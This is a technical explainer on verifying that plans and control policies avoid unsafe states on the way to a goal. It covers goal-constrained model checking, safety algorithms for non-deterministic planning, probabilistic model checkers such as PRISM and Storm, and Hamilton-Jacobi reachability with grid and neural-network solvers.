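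Run 2 is more debatable. Shrinah and Eder call its plan illegal because the competition's goals always require the diver to return. That is fair for the competition, but a user who asks only for the photo will get this plan from a planner that minimises the number of actions, since a third tank for the way back would add a step. The diver's survival depends on how the goal is worded, because nothing in the actions prevents drowning.

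Checking only the last state would also have given the "safe" verdict in run 4. A drowned diver has no tank to swim with and no second diver to bring one, so no action leads out of the drowning state. Any plan that ends with the diver on the surface must therefore have avoided it. The method is more useful for a hazard the diver can leave, such as the closed area u, because a plan could pass through it and still reach the goal.

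### How much searching it takes

To measure how much computation the method needs, Shrinah and Eder counted the states that each tool evaluated before it returned a result. Unlike running time, this count does not depend on the hardware.

Shrinah and Eder's first experiment used a model with four variables, each ranging from 0 to 31, which gives 32⁴ = 1,048,576 combinations. Each variable has one action that raises it by one and another that lowers it by one. The goal holds when one of the variables, called the critical variable, reaches 14. The error also occurs at a specific value of the critical variable, and they varied that value from 1 to 31.

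When the error lay below 14, goal-constrained checking evaluated more states than unconstrained checking. An unconstrained search can stop as soon as it reaches the error, but a goal-constrained search must also find a way to the goal. The count fell as the error moved closer to the goal.

When the error lay above 14, no valid counterexample existed, because the critical variable has to pass through 14 first and the guard stops the run there. The goal-constrained search therefore had to exhaust everything reachable, and its counts were highest on these tasks. Unconstrained checking reported errors that a planner could reach only by continuing past its goal.

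The second experiment used five variables ranging from 0 to 15 and no error, while the goal moved from 1 to 14. With no error to stop at, unconstrained Spin searched the whole model every time, so the number of states it evaluated stayed constant. Goal-constrained Spin evaluated fewer states, but the reduction was substantial only when the goal was close to the start, because the model's guard leaves more states reachable as the goal moves further away. With the goal at 1, the guard leaves only 2 of the critical variable's 16 values reachable, or 131,072 combinations of all five variables. With the goal at 14, it leaves 15 of the 16 values reachable, or 983,040 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

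MIPS-XXL, by contrast, evaluated more states with the goal constraint than without it when the goal was more than three steps deep. The planner has to track whether the violation has occurred, and that extra work outweighed the benefit of stopping early.

So the method takes more computation when there is a violation on the way to the goal, and with Spin it takes less when the model is safe. These are artificial models in which the goal and the error depend on the same counter, so they provide little evidence of how large either effect would be on a real planning problem. Shrinah and Eder left it to later work to compare how well the two methods scale.

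### Which planners the proof covers

Shrinah and Eder restrict their result to planners that never return redundant plans. This excludes some sound planners, because a sound planner can still return plans with unnecessary steps. They intended to examine a weaker condition later.

For a verdict of "safe", the proof needs only the weaker condition that plans stop when they first reach the goal. If a robot could enter u, return to s0 and then take the detour, that plan would be redundant, but the search would still cover it because the guard doesn't block any of it. The search misses only plans that continue after reaching g.

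Redundancy causes more trouble when the model checker does return a counterexample. Suppose the microwave also had a reset button that led from the error state back to the start. The sequence "start, reset, close the door, start" would break the rule and then heat the food, so it would violate p′ and the model checker could report it. But deleting the first two actions leaves a working plan, so the sequence is not a valid planning counterexample by Shrinah and Eder's definition. Their claim that the method returns only valid counterexamples is therefore too strong. An engineer would have to test each counterexample by trying to delete actions from it.

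The planner method also has no guard, so it can return a plan that reaches the goal, leaves it, breaks the rule and comes back.

Even a valid counterexample shows only that some planner could return the plan. If u were on the five-move route and the two-move route were safe, the method would report a violation even though a shortest-path planner would never pass through u. An "unsafe" result therefore applies to the model and the goal rather than to a particular planner. Erring in this direction is probably right, since engineers replace planners more readily than they rebuild models.

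### One goal at a time

Each check covers one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder consider this acceptable because planners also work on one problem at a time. To cover more, the verifier repeats the check for every goal, which they expect to be feasible because in practice only a few kinds of facts appear in goals, but this depends on the application. If ten facts can appear in a goal in any combination, there are 1,023 possible goals, and each initial state needs its own set of checks.

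If the old unconstrained check finds no violation from a given initial state, then every plan from that state is safe, whatever the goal. The goal-constrained checks are needed only when the unconstrained check finds a violation.

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that checks whether two planning models can solve the same set of problems for any set of objects. This helps when an engineer rewrites a model or a program learns one from data, but a safety result for one model may not hold for the other. For example, a model whose only moves are s0 to u and u to g can solve exactly the same problems as a model that also has a direct move from s0 to g. Every plan from s0 to g passes through u in the first model, but the shortest plan in the second avoids it.

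*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) replaces the search over plans with a proof about a program. The program, called a generalized plan, is a function that takes any state and goal in a domain and returns a plan. The proof language Lean checks the proof that the function is correct. Goals then don't need separate checks, but the proof covers only the plans that this function returns. A plan is correct if every action is applicable and the last state satisfies the goal, so a rule about the path would have to be part of the preconditions or the theorem.

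### Plans that stop halfway

The method ignores violations on runs that never reach the goal, and real systems sometimes abandon a plan partway. Stopping early doesn't break the rule, because if every state of the full plan satisfies p, so does every state up to the stopping point.

When a plan is abandoned, the danger comes from what the system does next. Suppose the diver has taken the photo at L1 and has one tank left for the swim back. The operator cancels the mission and sends the diver to a neighbouring location deeper in the cave. The diver uses the last tank to swim there and drowns. Run 4 does not cover this case, because it checked a different goal from a different initial state. Shrinah and Eder don't discuss abandoned plans. An operator who allows them would need to check each replacement goal from every state in which the original plan might stop.

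### Checking a verdict of "safe"

An "unsafe" verdict is easier for someone else to confirm than a "safe" one, because it comes with a plan that a validator can execute step by step. A "safe" verdict rests on a search that found no unsafe plan, and a bug in the search could produce the same result.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, check claims that a planning problem has no solution, which the planner method must establish to give a "safe" verdict. They explain that a proof of unsolvability can be exponentially longer than the planning problem in the worst case. Their system translates the problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and runs a fast model checker that nobody has proved correct. The model checker outputs a certificate, a record of its result that another program can check.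 A separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, then examines the certificate and should reject it if a bug made the model checker wrongly report that no plan exists.

The translation could still introduce errors, so Wang and Abdulaziz proved it correct as well. Shrinah and Eder translated the cave-diving model into Spin's language without such a proof, and stated that their Spin results hold only if the translation is valid.

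## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

So far, every move in the example has had exactly one result. Suppose instead that the corridor floor is slippery in two places, so the robot may slide into the closed area when it leaves a or c. The rest of the graph stays the same, including the move from u to g.

```
s0 → u  or  s0 → a     (the robot chooses)
a  → b, but may slip into u
b  → c
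c  → d, but may slip into u
d  → g
u  → g
```

A fixed plan no longer settles what the robot does. If the robot slips on the way out of a, it is in u, and the next move in the plan, from b to c, isn't available there. The robot needs a policy that also covers u. The detour policy follows the corridor and, after a slip, drives from u to g. It can produce three trajectories:

- s0, a, b, c, d, g
- s0, a, u, g
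- s0, a, b, c, u, g

All three trajectories end in g, and two of them pass through u. A validator that assumes every action has its intended outcome checks only the trajectory without a slip. To check the policy, a verifier has to follow every possible outcome of every action the policy picks.

### Working backwards from the unsafe state

Suppose first that the robot can slip, but the probability of each slip is unknown. A verifier can use a backward fixpoint to check whether any policy keeps the robot out of u regardless of which slips occur. It starts with the unsafe set and repeatedly adds any state where every available action has at least one possible outcome already in the set. It stops when there are no more states to add.

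1. The set starts as {u}.
2. The verifier adds a and c, because the only move out of each may slip into u.
3. It adds b, whose only move leads to c, and s0, whose two moves lead to u and a.
4. It adds nothing more. The only move from d leads to g, and at g the robot simply stays.

Only d and g remain outside the set. The order in which states are added doesn't change the result, so a program could add c, b, a and s0 one at a time. Without the slips, the verifier would have stopped at {u}, because s0 would have had a safe move to a.

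*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) calls a state safe if some policy avoids the unsafe set from there under every possible outcome. All other states form the unsafe region. This definition is stricter than being outside the unsafe set. The robot at b is outside the closed area, but no policy can guarantee that it stays out. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) compares this to a car that hasn't crashed yet but is going too fast to brake.

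A fault is a decision that may take the system from a safe state into the unsafe region. The example graph has none, because the only move out of a safe state is from d to g. If the robot could also wait at s0, then s0 would be safe, because the robot could stay there forever without entering u, and safety here doesn't require reaching the goal. Moving to a would then be a fault, even on runs where the robot doesn't slip.

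### Three ways to decide whether a state is safe

Schmalz and Jain call their version of the backward fixpoint Prop-U. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, which is probably the best possible worst case, but it must first list every unsafe state. The test problems have up to 80 integer variables, and their failure conditions cover exponentially many states, so Prop-U ran out of memory. Binary decision diagrams, which encode the sets compactly, also grew too large after a few steps.

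An older algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forwards from the state in question. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. It tries one action, follows each of its outcomes, and goes back to try another action if any outcome turns out to be unsafe. If a path returns to a state that the search is still examining, TarjanSafe provisionally accepts the loop, since a system that circles among harmless states never fails. It records a state as definitely safe only after it has examined the whole group of states that such loops connect.

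This works well when a safe policy is easy to guess, because the search then visits little more than the states that policy needs. But until the firm verdict, TarjanSafe may examine the same state again each time a new path leads to it. Schmalz and Jain built a family of problems that triggers this repetition. Each layer has two states, every action may lead to either state of the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. Every state is safe, but TarjanSafe has to follow every path to establish this. With 20 layers, there are 42 states and 2²⁰ paths, more than a million.

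Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with a preferred action for each state and explores everything that might follow. If every action in a state may lead to a state already marked unsafe, iPI permanently marks that state unsafe too. Otherwise it switches to an action that still looks safe. It needs repeated passes because, in a graph with loops, it can accept a state before finding that a state further along is unsafe. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there can't be more passes than states.

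| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | Size of the unsafe set | Number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | Size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential in the number of actions |
| iPI | Size of the smallest safe policy | Number of transitions times number of states |

On the benchmarks, which included block stacking, transport and balancing a pendulum, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost every state within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must circle a track forever without hitting an obstacle. iPI scaled exponentially better on this task at confirming that states were safe. The two were still similar on unsafe states, because a search can often show that a state is unsafe long before trying every path. Schmalz and Jain modelled the game on their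 layered problems, so the result shows that the worst case can arise in a plausible task, but not that it is common.

### Finding the bad decision in a learned policy

These algorithms matter mainly for policies learned by trial and error, which are usually neural networks. Training rewards these policies for reaching goals and penalises them for failures, but this doesn't guarantee that they are safe. Jain and colleagues test learned policies in three steps.

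1. They simulate the policy and favour outcomes that bring the system closer to the unsafe set, until some run enters it.
2. For the states on that run, they ask whether a safe policy existed. If one did, the failure was avoidable from there, and they call the state a bug.
3. They go backwards along the run to find the fault, the decision that left the safe region.

Step 2 avoids blaming the policy for accidents that no driver could have prevented, such as an object flying into the car. Step 3 is necessary because a "bug" state can occur many steps before the mistake. For example, a car that accelerates into a wall was already in a bug state when it correctly turned a corner 27 steps earlier. Using TarjanSafe, Jain and colleagues found at least one fault in 86% of their test cases, and almost always exactly one.

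Cascioli and colleagues use the faults to repair policies. Their policies are collections of decision trees that give each action a score, and the repair changes the scores as little as possible while forcing a different action in each faulty state. They then test the new policy and repeat. With very few exceptions, the repaired policies were unsafe from fewer starting states and reached the goal at least as often as before. Formal verification of the final policy often ran out of time, though it succeeded in some cases.

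In principle, the loop always ends with a safe policy if the model is finite and every starting state is safe, but the slippery corridor has a starting state that is not safe. The corridor contains no faults, so the method would find nothing to repair even in a policy that goes straight through u. Cascioli and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a goal can require some risk, and they leave limits on the probability of failure to future work.

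### How likely is a safe run?

If we consider only what could happen, the direct route and the detour are equally unsafe, which is little help to someone choosing between them. We can distinguish them by giving the slips probabilities. Suppose each slip has probability 0.1, so the move out of a leads to b with probability 0.9 and to u with probability 0.1, and likewise for c. The model is now a Markov decision process.

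Let x(s) be the probability that the detour policy, starting in state s, satisfies the reach-avoid property ¬u U g. The property already holds at g and has already failed at u. Every other value is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

```
x(g)  = 1
x(u)  = 0
x(d)  = x(g)                   = 1
x(c)  = 0.9 x(d) + 0.1 x(u)    = 0.9
x(b)  = x(c)                   = 0.9
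x(a)  = 0.9 x(b) + 0.1 x(u)    = 0.81
x(s0) = x(a)                   = 0.81
```

For the plain goal F g, the equations are the same except that x(u) = x(g) = 1, because the robot can still drive from u to g. Every value is then 1, so checking only the end state would show certain success even though 19% of runs pass through the closed area.

These equations describe one policy. To find the best one, a probabilistic model checker takes the maximum over the available actions in each state:

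x(s) = max over actions α of Σ P(s, α, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, α, s′) is the probability that action α leads from s to s′. At s0 the choice is between 0 for the direct route and 0.81 for the detour, so the maximum is 0.81. If the graph has loops, the equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. For example, a robot that can wait at s0 satisfies them with any x(s0) from 0.81 to 1, but waiting can't actually improve its chances.

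### What PRISM and Storm return

PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates PRISM with a robot on a grid that should reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. For the slippery corridor, the PRISM query `Pmax=? [ !"u" U "g" ]` returns the highest probability of doing this under any policy, which is 0.81. Replacing `Pmax` with `Pmin` returns the lowest, which is 0 because one of the policies takes the direct route.

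A user can also ask whether the probability meets a bound, as in `P>=0.8 [ !"u" U "g" ]`. *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM manual, explains that the bound must hold for all policies. The answer here is therefore "false", even though the detour meets the bound. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether every policy meets the bound, from synthesis, which looks for one that does.

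Storm computes a value for every state, along with a policy that achieves the maximum. For a plain reachability question, that policy needs to consider only the current state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game where players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best policy wins with probability 0.63. Storm can also fix a given policy in the model and compute its probability of satisfying another property, which is the useful check when the policy already exists. For example, the policy with the best chance of winning collected all the cherries with probability 0.77, while another policy could reach 0.91.

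The computed probabilities can be less exact than they look. Most tools use value iteration, which starts from rough values and reapplies the equations until the values barely change. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) warns that the usual stopping rule doesn't guarantee the stated precision. Suppose a robot stuck in mud gets out towards g with probability one in ten million per attempt, slides into u with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. Its true chance of reaching g safely is 0.5, but the computed value rises by at most one ten-millionth per round, so a tool that stops when changes fall below one millionth would report nearly 0. Storm offers slower methods with guaranteed error bounds, and exact arithmetic for many properties.

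Large policies are a harder obstacle. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) encoded neural networks as ordinary model components and ran five general-purpose model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, on the resulting models. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per run, only one Storm run finished. Their specialised method completed its analysis on 16 of 32 problems. For one block-stacking policy, it found that the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state was between 0.17 and 0.19.

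### Worst-case guarantee or probability bound?

A worst-case guarantee requires only a list of possible outcomes. If no outcome leads to u, the robot stays out of it no matter how often the floor is wet. Verifiers of continuous systems often treat disturbances such as wind the same way. A probability bound is available in many more situations, including this corridor, but it depends on the probabilities in the model. If the designer knows only that each slip has a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the detour's chance of a safe run could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.90.

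Volk and colleagues measured this sensitivity in the board game. They let the probability of each face of the die range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning was then 0.43 with the least favourable die and 0.80 with the most favourable. This small uncertainty about the die affected the chance of winning far more than the players' skill did.

The probability of staying safe also falls with repetition. A robot that makes the trip ten times, with independent slips, stays out of u on all ten with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. Even at 0.999 per trip, the chance of a thousand safe trips is about 37%. Engineers should therefore state whether a probability bound covers a trip, an hour or the lifetime of the machine. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that technical standards for safety-critical systems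 set acceptable failure probabilities or rates, which gives engineers a figure to check against.

When the required probability is 1, the probabilistic and worst-case guarantees are equivalent for avoiding u. If a policy avoids u with probability 1 on a finite model, none of its runs reach u, because any run that did would have positive probability. The two guarantees can differ for reaching g. Suppose a robot's motor fails to start on one attempt in ten, and the robot keeps trying. The motor will start with probability 1, but in the worst case it fails every time. Planning researchers usually exclude that case by assuming fairness, meaning that an action repeated forever must eventually produce each of its possible outcomes.

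### When there is only a simulator

All of these calculations need a model with its outcomes written down. Sometimes engineers have only a simulator, or the robot itself. They can then run the policy many times and count the safe runs, a method called statistical model checking. It produces an estimate with a statement of confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, an estimate from n independent runs is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if

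n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A sample of 18,445 runs is enough to estimate the detour's 0.81 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This means that if engineers repeated the whole experiment many times, at most one estimate in twenty would be off by more than 0.01. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

The runs have to be a fair sample. Jain and colleagues look for failures using simulations that deliberately favour dangerous outcomes, so the share of failures among those runs doesn't estimate the real probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that statistical model checking works best when the model leaves no choices open and the property has a time limit. A simulator can't try every policy, so its estimate applies only to the one it ran. Without a deadline, a run that hasn't reached g yet can't be counted as a success or a failure.

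Engineers need more runs to check for rarer hazards. If a thousand runs never visit u, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a visit is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a visit.

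## How is the question answered for continuous motion and disturbances?

The backward fixpoint adds states one at a time, which works for the corridor graph, but a robot moving along a line passes through infinitely many positions on even a short trip. Engineers describe such motion with a differential equation, x′ = f(x), where x is the state and x′ is its rate of change. A verifier can still work backwards from the unsafe set, but the designer has to decide whether it should check only the last moment or every moment before it as well.

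### Sets and tubes

The backward reachable set contains the starting states from which the system is in the unsafe set at the final time T. The backward reachable tube contains the starting states from which the system is in the unsafe set at some time from 0 to T.

Suppose a robot moves along a line at a constant speed of 1, so x′ = 1. The unsafe set is the interval [2, 3] and the horizon is 5. A robot that starts at x₀ finishes at x₀ + 5, which is in the unsafe interval if x₀ is between −3 and −2, so the backward reachable set is [−3, −2]. The robot is in the interval at some point if it starts at or below 3 and reaches 2 by time 5, so the backward reachable tube is [−3, 3].

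A robot that starts at 0 finishes at 5, outside the interval, but it is inside from time 2 to time 3, so 0 is in the tube but not in the set. A longer horizon doesn't fix this. With a horizon of 100, the set is [−98, −97], which leaves out nearly every start that leads through the interval, while the tube is [−98, 3].

*Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (Kirchner, Ball and colleagues, 2020) gives the same reason for computing tubes. Terminology varies, so readers should check which times a result covers. For example, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) computes tubes but calls them "backward reachable sets".

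### From yes or no to a number

Numerical methods need a quantity that varies smoothly from state to state, so verifiers replace the unsafe set with a function. For the interval [2, 3], they can use l(x) = |x − 2.5| − 0.5, which is the distance to the nearest edge, with a minus sign inside the interval. All the functions below are likewise zero or negative inside the set they describe and positive outside it.

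For the robot that starts at 0, the end-time value is l(5) = 2.0, so the robot finishes two units clear of the interval. The minimum over time is l(2.5) = −0.5, when the robot is halfway through the interval. The backward reachable set contains the starts whose end-time value is at most zero, and the tube contains those whose minimum over time is at most zero. A positive minimum is also the robot's closest distance to the interval. From a start at 3.4, for instance, the robot never comes closer than 0.4.

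### A game against the disturbance

Real systems have a controller and are subject to disturbances such as wind, so the equation becomes x′ = f(x, u, d), where the control u and the disturbance d are each limited to a known range. To get a worst-case guarantee, verifiers treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses u to maximize the value and the other chooses d to minimize it. The tube then contains the states from which the disturbance player can force the system into the unsafe set whatever the controller does.

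For example, let x′ = u + d, where the control u ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the disturbance d from −1 to 1. The disturbance is stronger by 0.5, so in 5 units of time it can push the robot 2.5 units whatever the controller does. The tube for the interval [2, 3] is therefore [−0.5, 5.5]. If we swap the two ranges, the controller can always cancel the disturbance, and the tube is just [2, 3].

Let V(x, t) be the end-time value when the system is in state x at time t and both players play optimally from then on. Along an optimal trajectory V stays constant, because it already takes the rest of the game into account. V could change because time passes or because the state moves, so these two effects must cancel. This gives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation (or Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, when there are two players):

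```
∂V/∂t + H = 0,   with V(x, T) = l(x)
H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)
```

Here ∇V is the gradient, the rate at which V changes as the state moves in each direction. H is the rate at which the motion changes V when each player makes the best choice at that moment. A solver starts at time T, where V equals l, and works backwards to time 0. The robot with constant speed has no choices to make, and the solution is V(x, t) = l(x + T − t), so V(0, 0) = l(5) = 2.0 as before.

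The order of "max" and "min" determines which player can react to the other. Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance player see the controller's present input but not its future ones. This advantage can only enlarge the tube, so any error is on the side of caution. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the assumption is appropriate even though wind doesn't react to a controller, because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control.

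The game can be too pessimistic about uncertain quantities that stay fixed. If an engineer is unsure of a vehicle's weight and treats it as a disturbance, the calculation allows the weight to jump up and down during the trip.

### Freezing the system once it enters

The equation above computes the backward reachable set, so it misses the robot that drives through the unsafe set. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the controller could "avoid" this set by entering it and leaving by the other side before time runs out.

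They fix this by giving the disturbance player one more input, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it stops. The disturbance player can then freeze the system in the unsafe set until the horizon, so the end-time check detects the violation. In the example, the best time to freeze the robot is 2.5. This makes the end-time value −0.5, the same as the minimum over time without freezing.

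The disturbance player picks the factor that makes the rate of change smallest. If H is negative, that factor is 1, and if H is positive, it is 0. The equation therefore becomes:

```
∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0,   with V(x, T) = l(x)
```

As the solver works backwards, the value at a given position can only fall or stay the same. For example, l is −0.3 at position 2.7. One unit of time before the horizon, the original equation gives this position a value of l(3.7) = 0.7, because the robot will have left the interval by the end. The modified equation keeps the value at −0.3.

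Freezing doesn't cause false alarms, because a frozen system visits only states that the moving system would also have visited. If the controller can keep the moving system out of the unsafe set at all times, freezing only stops it at a safe state. If the controller can't, the disturbance player can steer the system into that set and freeze it there. Mitchell and colleagues' proof consists of these two cases and shows that the exact solution of the modified equation gives exactly the tube.

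Combining the backward reachable sets for every horizon up to T gives the tube without the modification when the system's only input steers it towards the chosen set. Kirchner and colleagues use this relation for such a system. It can fail when the controller is trying to keep the system out of the set. Suppose the controller can vary the robot's speed between 1 and 2 but can't stop. From 0, the robot must cross [2, 3] before time 5, so the tube contains 0. But at speed 1 the robot is in the interval from time 2 to 3, and at speed 2 from time 1 to 1.5. Because the robot isn't certain to be inside at any single moment, none of the backward reachable sets contains 0, and combining them would wrongly classify 0 as safe.

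The solution also gives a controller. If the system starts outside the tube, the control that achieves the maximum in H keeps it out of the unsafe set up to the horizon. Engineers often use this controller as a filter that overrides the planner's actions only when the system gets close to the tube.

Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to air traffic, where the unsafe set contains the states in which two aircraft are within five nautical miles of each other. On about 1,600 examples from the centre that controls the airspace over northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

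### Reaching the goal without entering the unsafe set

The tube settles the safety part of the reach-avoid property but not whether the robot reaches its goal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) combines both parts in one optimal control problem, and *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to moving goals and obstacles.

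Let r describe the goal set and g the permitted region, which is everything outside the unsafe set. By the same sign convention, r is at most zero in the goal and g is at most zero where the system is allowed to be. The value of a trajectory is

```
min over arrival times τ of  max( r(x(τ)),  max over s ≤ τ of g(x(s)) )
```

For each possible arrival time, the formula takes the larger of the goal function at that time and the worst constraint value up to then. The result is at most zero only if the robot is in the goal at that time and has stayed in the permitted region on the way. The outer minimum gives the result for the best arrival time.

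Suppose the constant-speed robot's goal is [4, 6]. Then r(x) = |x − 5| − 1 and g(x) = −l(x) = 0.5 − |x − 2.5|. The table gives the values for three starting points.

| Start | r at the best arrival time | Worst g up to then | Reach-avoid value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reaches the goal through the unsafe interval |
| 3.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Reaches the goal safely |
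| 7 | 1 | −4 | 1 | Stays safe but never reaches the goal |

A check of the goal alone would accept every start from −1 to 6. The reach-avoid value rejects starts below 3 because their paths to the goal pass through the unsafe interval. At exactly 3 the value is zero, so the formula accepts that start even though it lies in the unsafe interval [2, 3]. Fisac and colleagues avoid this conflict by excluding the boundary from the obstacle.

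A value of zero or less means success, so the controller now minimises the value and the disturbance player maximises it. Fisac and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid set is no larger when the disturbance player reacts to the controller than when the controller reacts to the disturbance. A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore let the disturbance player react to the controller here too.

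Their solver works backwards in time and does three things at each step:

1. It updates V with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.
2. Where r is smaller than V, it replaces V with r, because the system could count as having arrived now.
3. Where g is larger than V, it replaces V with g, because the system is breaking the constraint now, or coming closer to breaking it than at any later moment before arrival.

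Because the constraint comes last, it also covers the moment of arrival, as in Xue and colleagues' definition. *Reach-Avoid Problems via Sum-of-Squares Optimization and Dynamic Programming* (Landry, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the constraint only before arrival, as the finite-trajectory "until" does.

In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, an obstacle moves down at twice the speed of the vehicle. The solution excludes a triangle of positions just below the obstacle. A vehicle there hasn't hit anything yet, but the obstacle will hit it before it can get out of the way.

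Like "until", the reach-avoid value does not account for what happens after arrival. If the goal were [0, 1], a robot starting at 0 would score −0.5 even though it then drives into the unsafe interval. Fisac and colleagues also give a variant that uses the worst constraint value over the whole horizon, under which the same robot scores 0.5. Neither formula requires the robot to stay in the goal.

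### What a grid costs

The standard solvers store V at the points of a grid that covers the state space. A grid with M points for each of n state variables has Mⁿ points. At 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per point, three variables take 8 megabytes, four take 800 megabytes and six take 8 terabytes. Hirsch and Herbert (2025) report in *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* that the method typically becomes intractable at about six variables. A drone that moves and turns in three dimensions has about twelve.

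Even a grid small enough to compute gives only an approximation. On an aircraft problem with a known solution, Mitchell and colleagues' largest error was about one grid cell, and their average error was below 3% of a cell. They warn that the computed tube can be too large or too small, so a solver may wrongly classify a state just inside the true tube as safe. The theorem covers only the exact solution of the equation, not the grid approximation.

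Some methods reduce the problem and keep at least part of the guarantee. Hirsch and Herbert remove variables that settle much faster than the others. In one of their models, cells quickly process a series of chemicals while the population grows slowly, and only three slow variables remain after the reduction. They prove that the smaller model gives inner and outer bounds on the true backward reachable set if the two timescales are far enough apart. The theorem gives no minimum separation, and in another of their examples the bounds did not necessarily hold when the separation was too small.

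Landry and colleagues restrict the system and the sets to polynomials, which lets them compute a reach-avoid set that is smaller than the true one but keeps the guarantee. They use this method to analyse two cars with six state variables in total.

Another option is to solve for one starting state at a time. Kirchner and colleagues did this for a helicopter whose engine has failed. The model has six state variables, and the goal set contains the states near the ground with low enough speed for a safe landing. Here the tube is the safe region, and everything outside it is unsafe. They search for the best landing trajectory and freezing factor together, so they don't have to fix the landing time in advance. If the search misses a possible landing, the method treats a safe flight condition as unsafe, which is a cautious error.

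### Neural networks in place of the grid

Since 2021, many researchers have replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) traces this line of work to a solver called DeepReach. Researchers train the network by picking random states and times, measuring how far its output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusting the network to shrink that error, called the residual. This training doesn't require computing the true solution first.

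The choice of training points matters a lot because random points in a large space rarely fall near the boundary of the tube. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) simulate trajectories using the control and disturbance computed from the current network, with some noise added, and train on the states those trajectories visit.

They compared this with a more complicated version of DeepReach that also learns from short-range plans. In the table, the relative error is the size of the error in V divided by the size of V. The overlap compares the states the network classifies as safe with those that stay safe in simulation, and 1 is a perfect match.

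| Problem | State variables | Relative error: steering | Relative error: DeepReach version | Overlap: steering | Overlap: DeepReach version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Race car | 7 | no exact solution | no exact solution | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | no exact solution | no exact solution | 0.95 | 0.99 |
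| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The steering method did badly on the race car. Park and Tu suggest that the car's equations are so sensitive to numerical error that the simulated trajectories drift from the real ones, and the network then trains on the wrong states. They also ran the 40-variable problem with up to 500 variables. But the seven-variable car was harder than the 40-variable problem, so the number of variables is a poor guide to what these solvers can handle. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 variables, for reach-avoid problems as well as tubes.

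These figures are not guarantees. The overlap counts both kinds of mistake equally, although only one of them is dangerous. The simulations also use the disturbance that the network predicts is worst, so they will miss any more harmful one.

*ConDR* (2026) notes that a neural solver recovers the exact V only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. Where the residual is positive, it pushes the estimate above the true value, so an unsafe state can pass as safe. *ConDR* therefore aims for estimates that err on the low side, since those errors cause only false alarms.

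Users can also raise the threshold for "safe" above zero until, say, no more than one in a thousand sampled states is unsafe but passes as safe. This calibration gives a statistical guarantee about randomly chosen starts, but a particular unsafe start may still pass. Park and Tu note that their method is compatible with such calibration, though the figures in the table don't include it.

*HJRNO*, by Li and Chen (2025), uses a neural operator, a network that takes a whole function as input. Given the function that describes an obstacle, it returns the value function for the tube, with relative errors of 0.002 to 0.044 on new test cases. It takes 1 to 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.05 to 2.6 seconds for a grid solver. This speed is useful for a robot whose surroundings keep changing. Li and Chen show with two obstacles that adding up stored tubes for each obstacle is not a substitute for computing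 the tube for both together, presumably because a car that swerves around one may have no room left to avoid the other.

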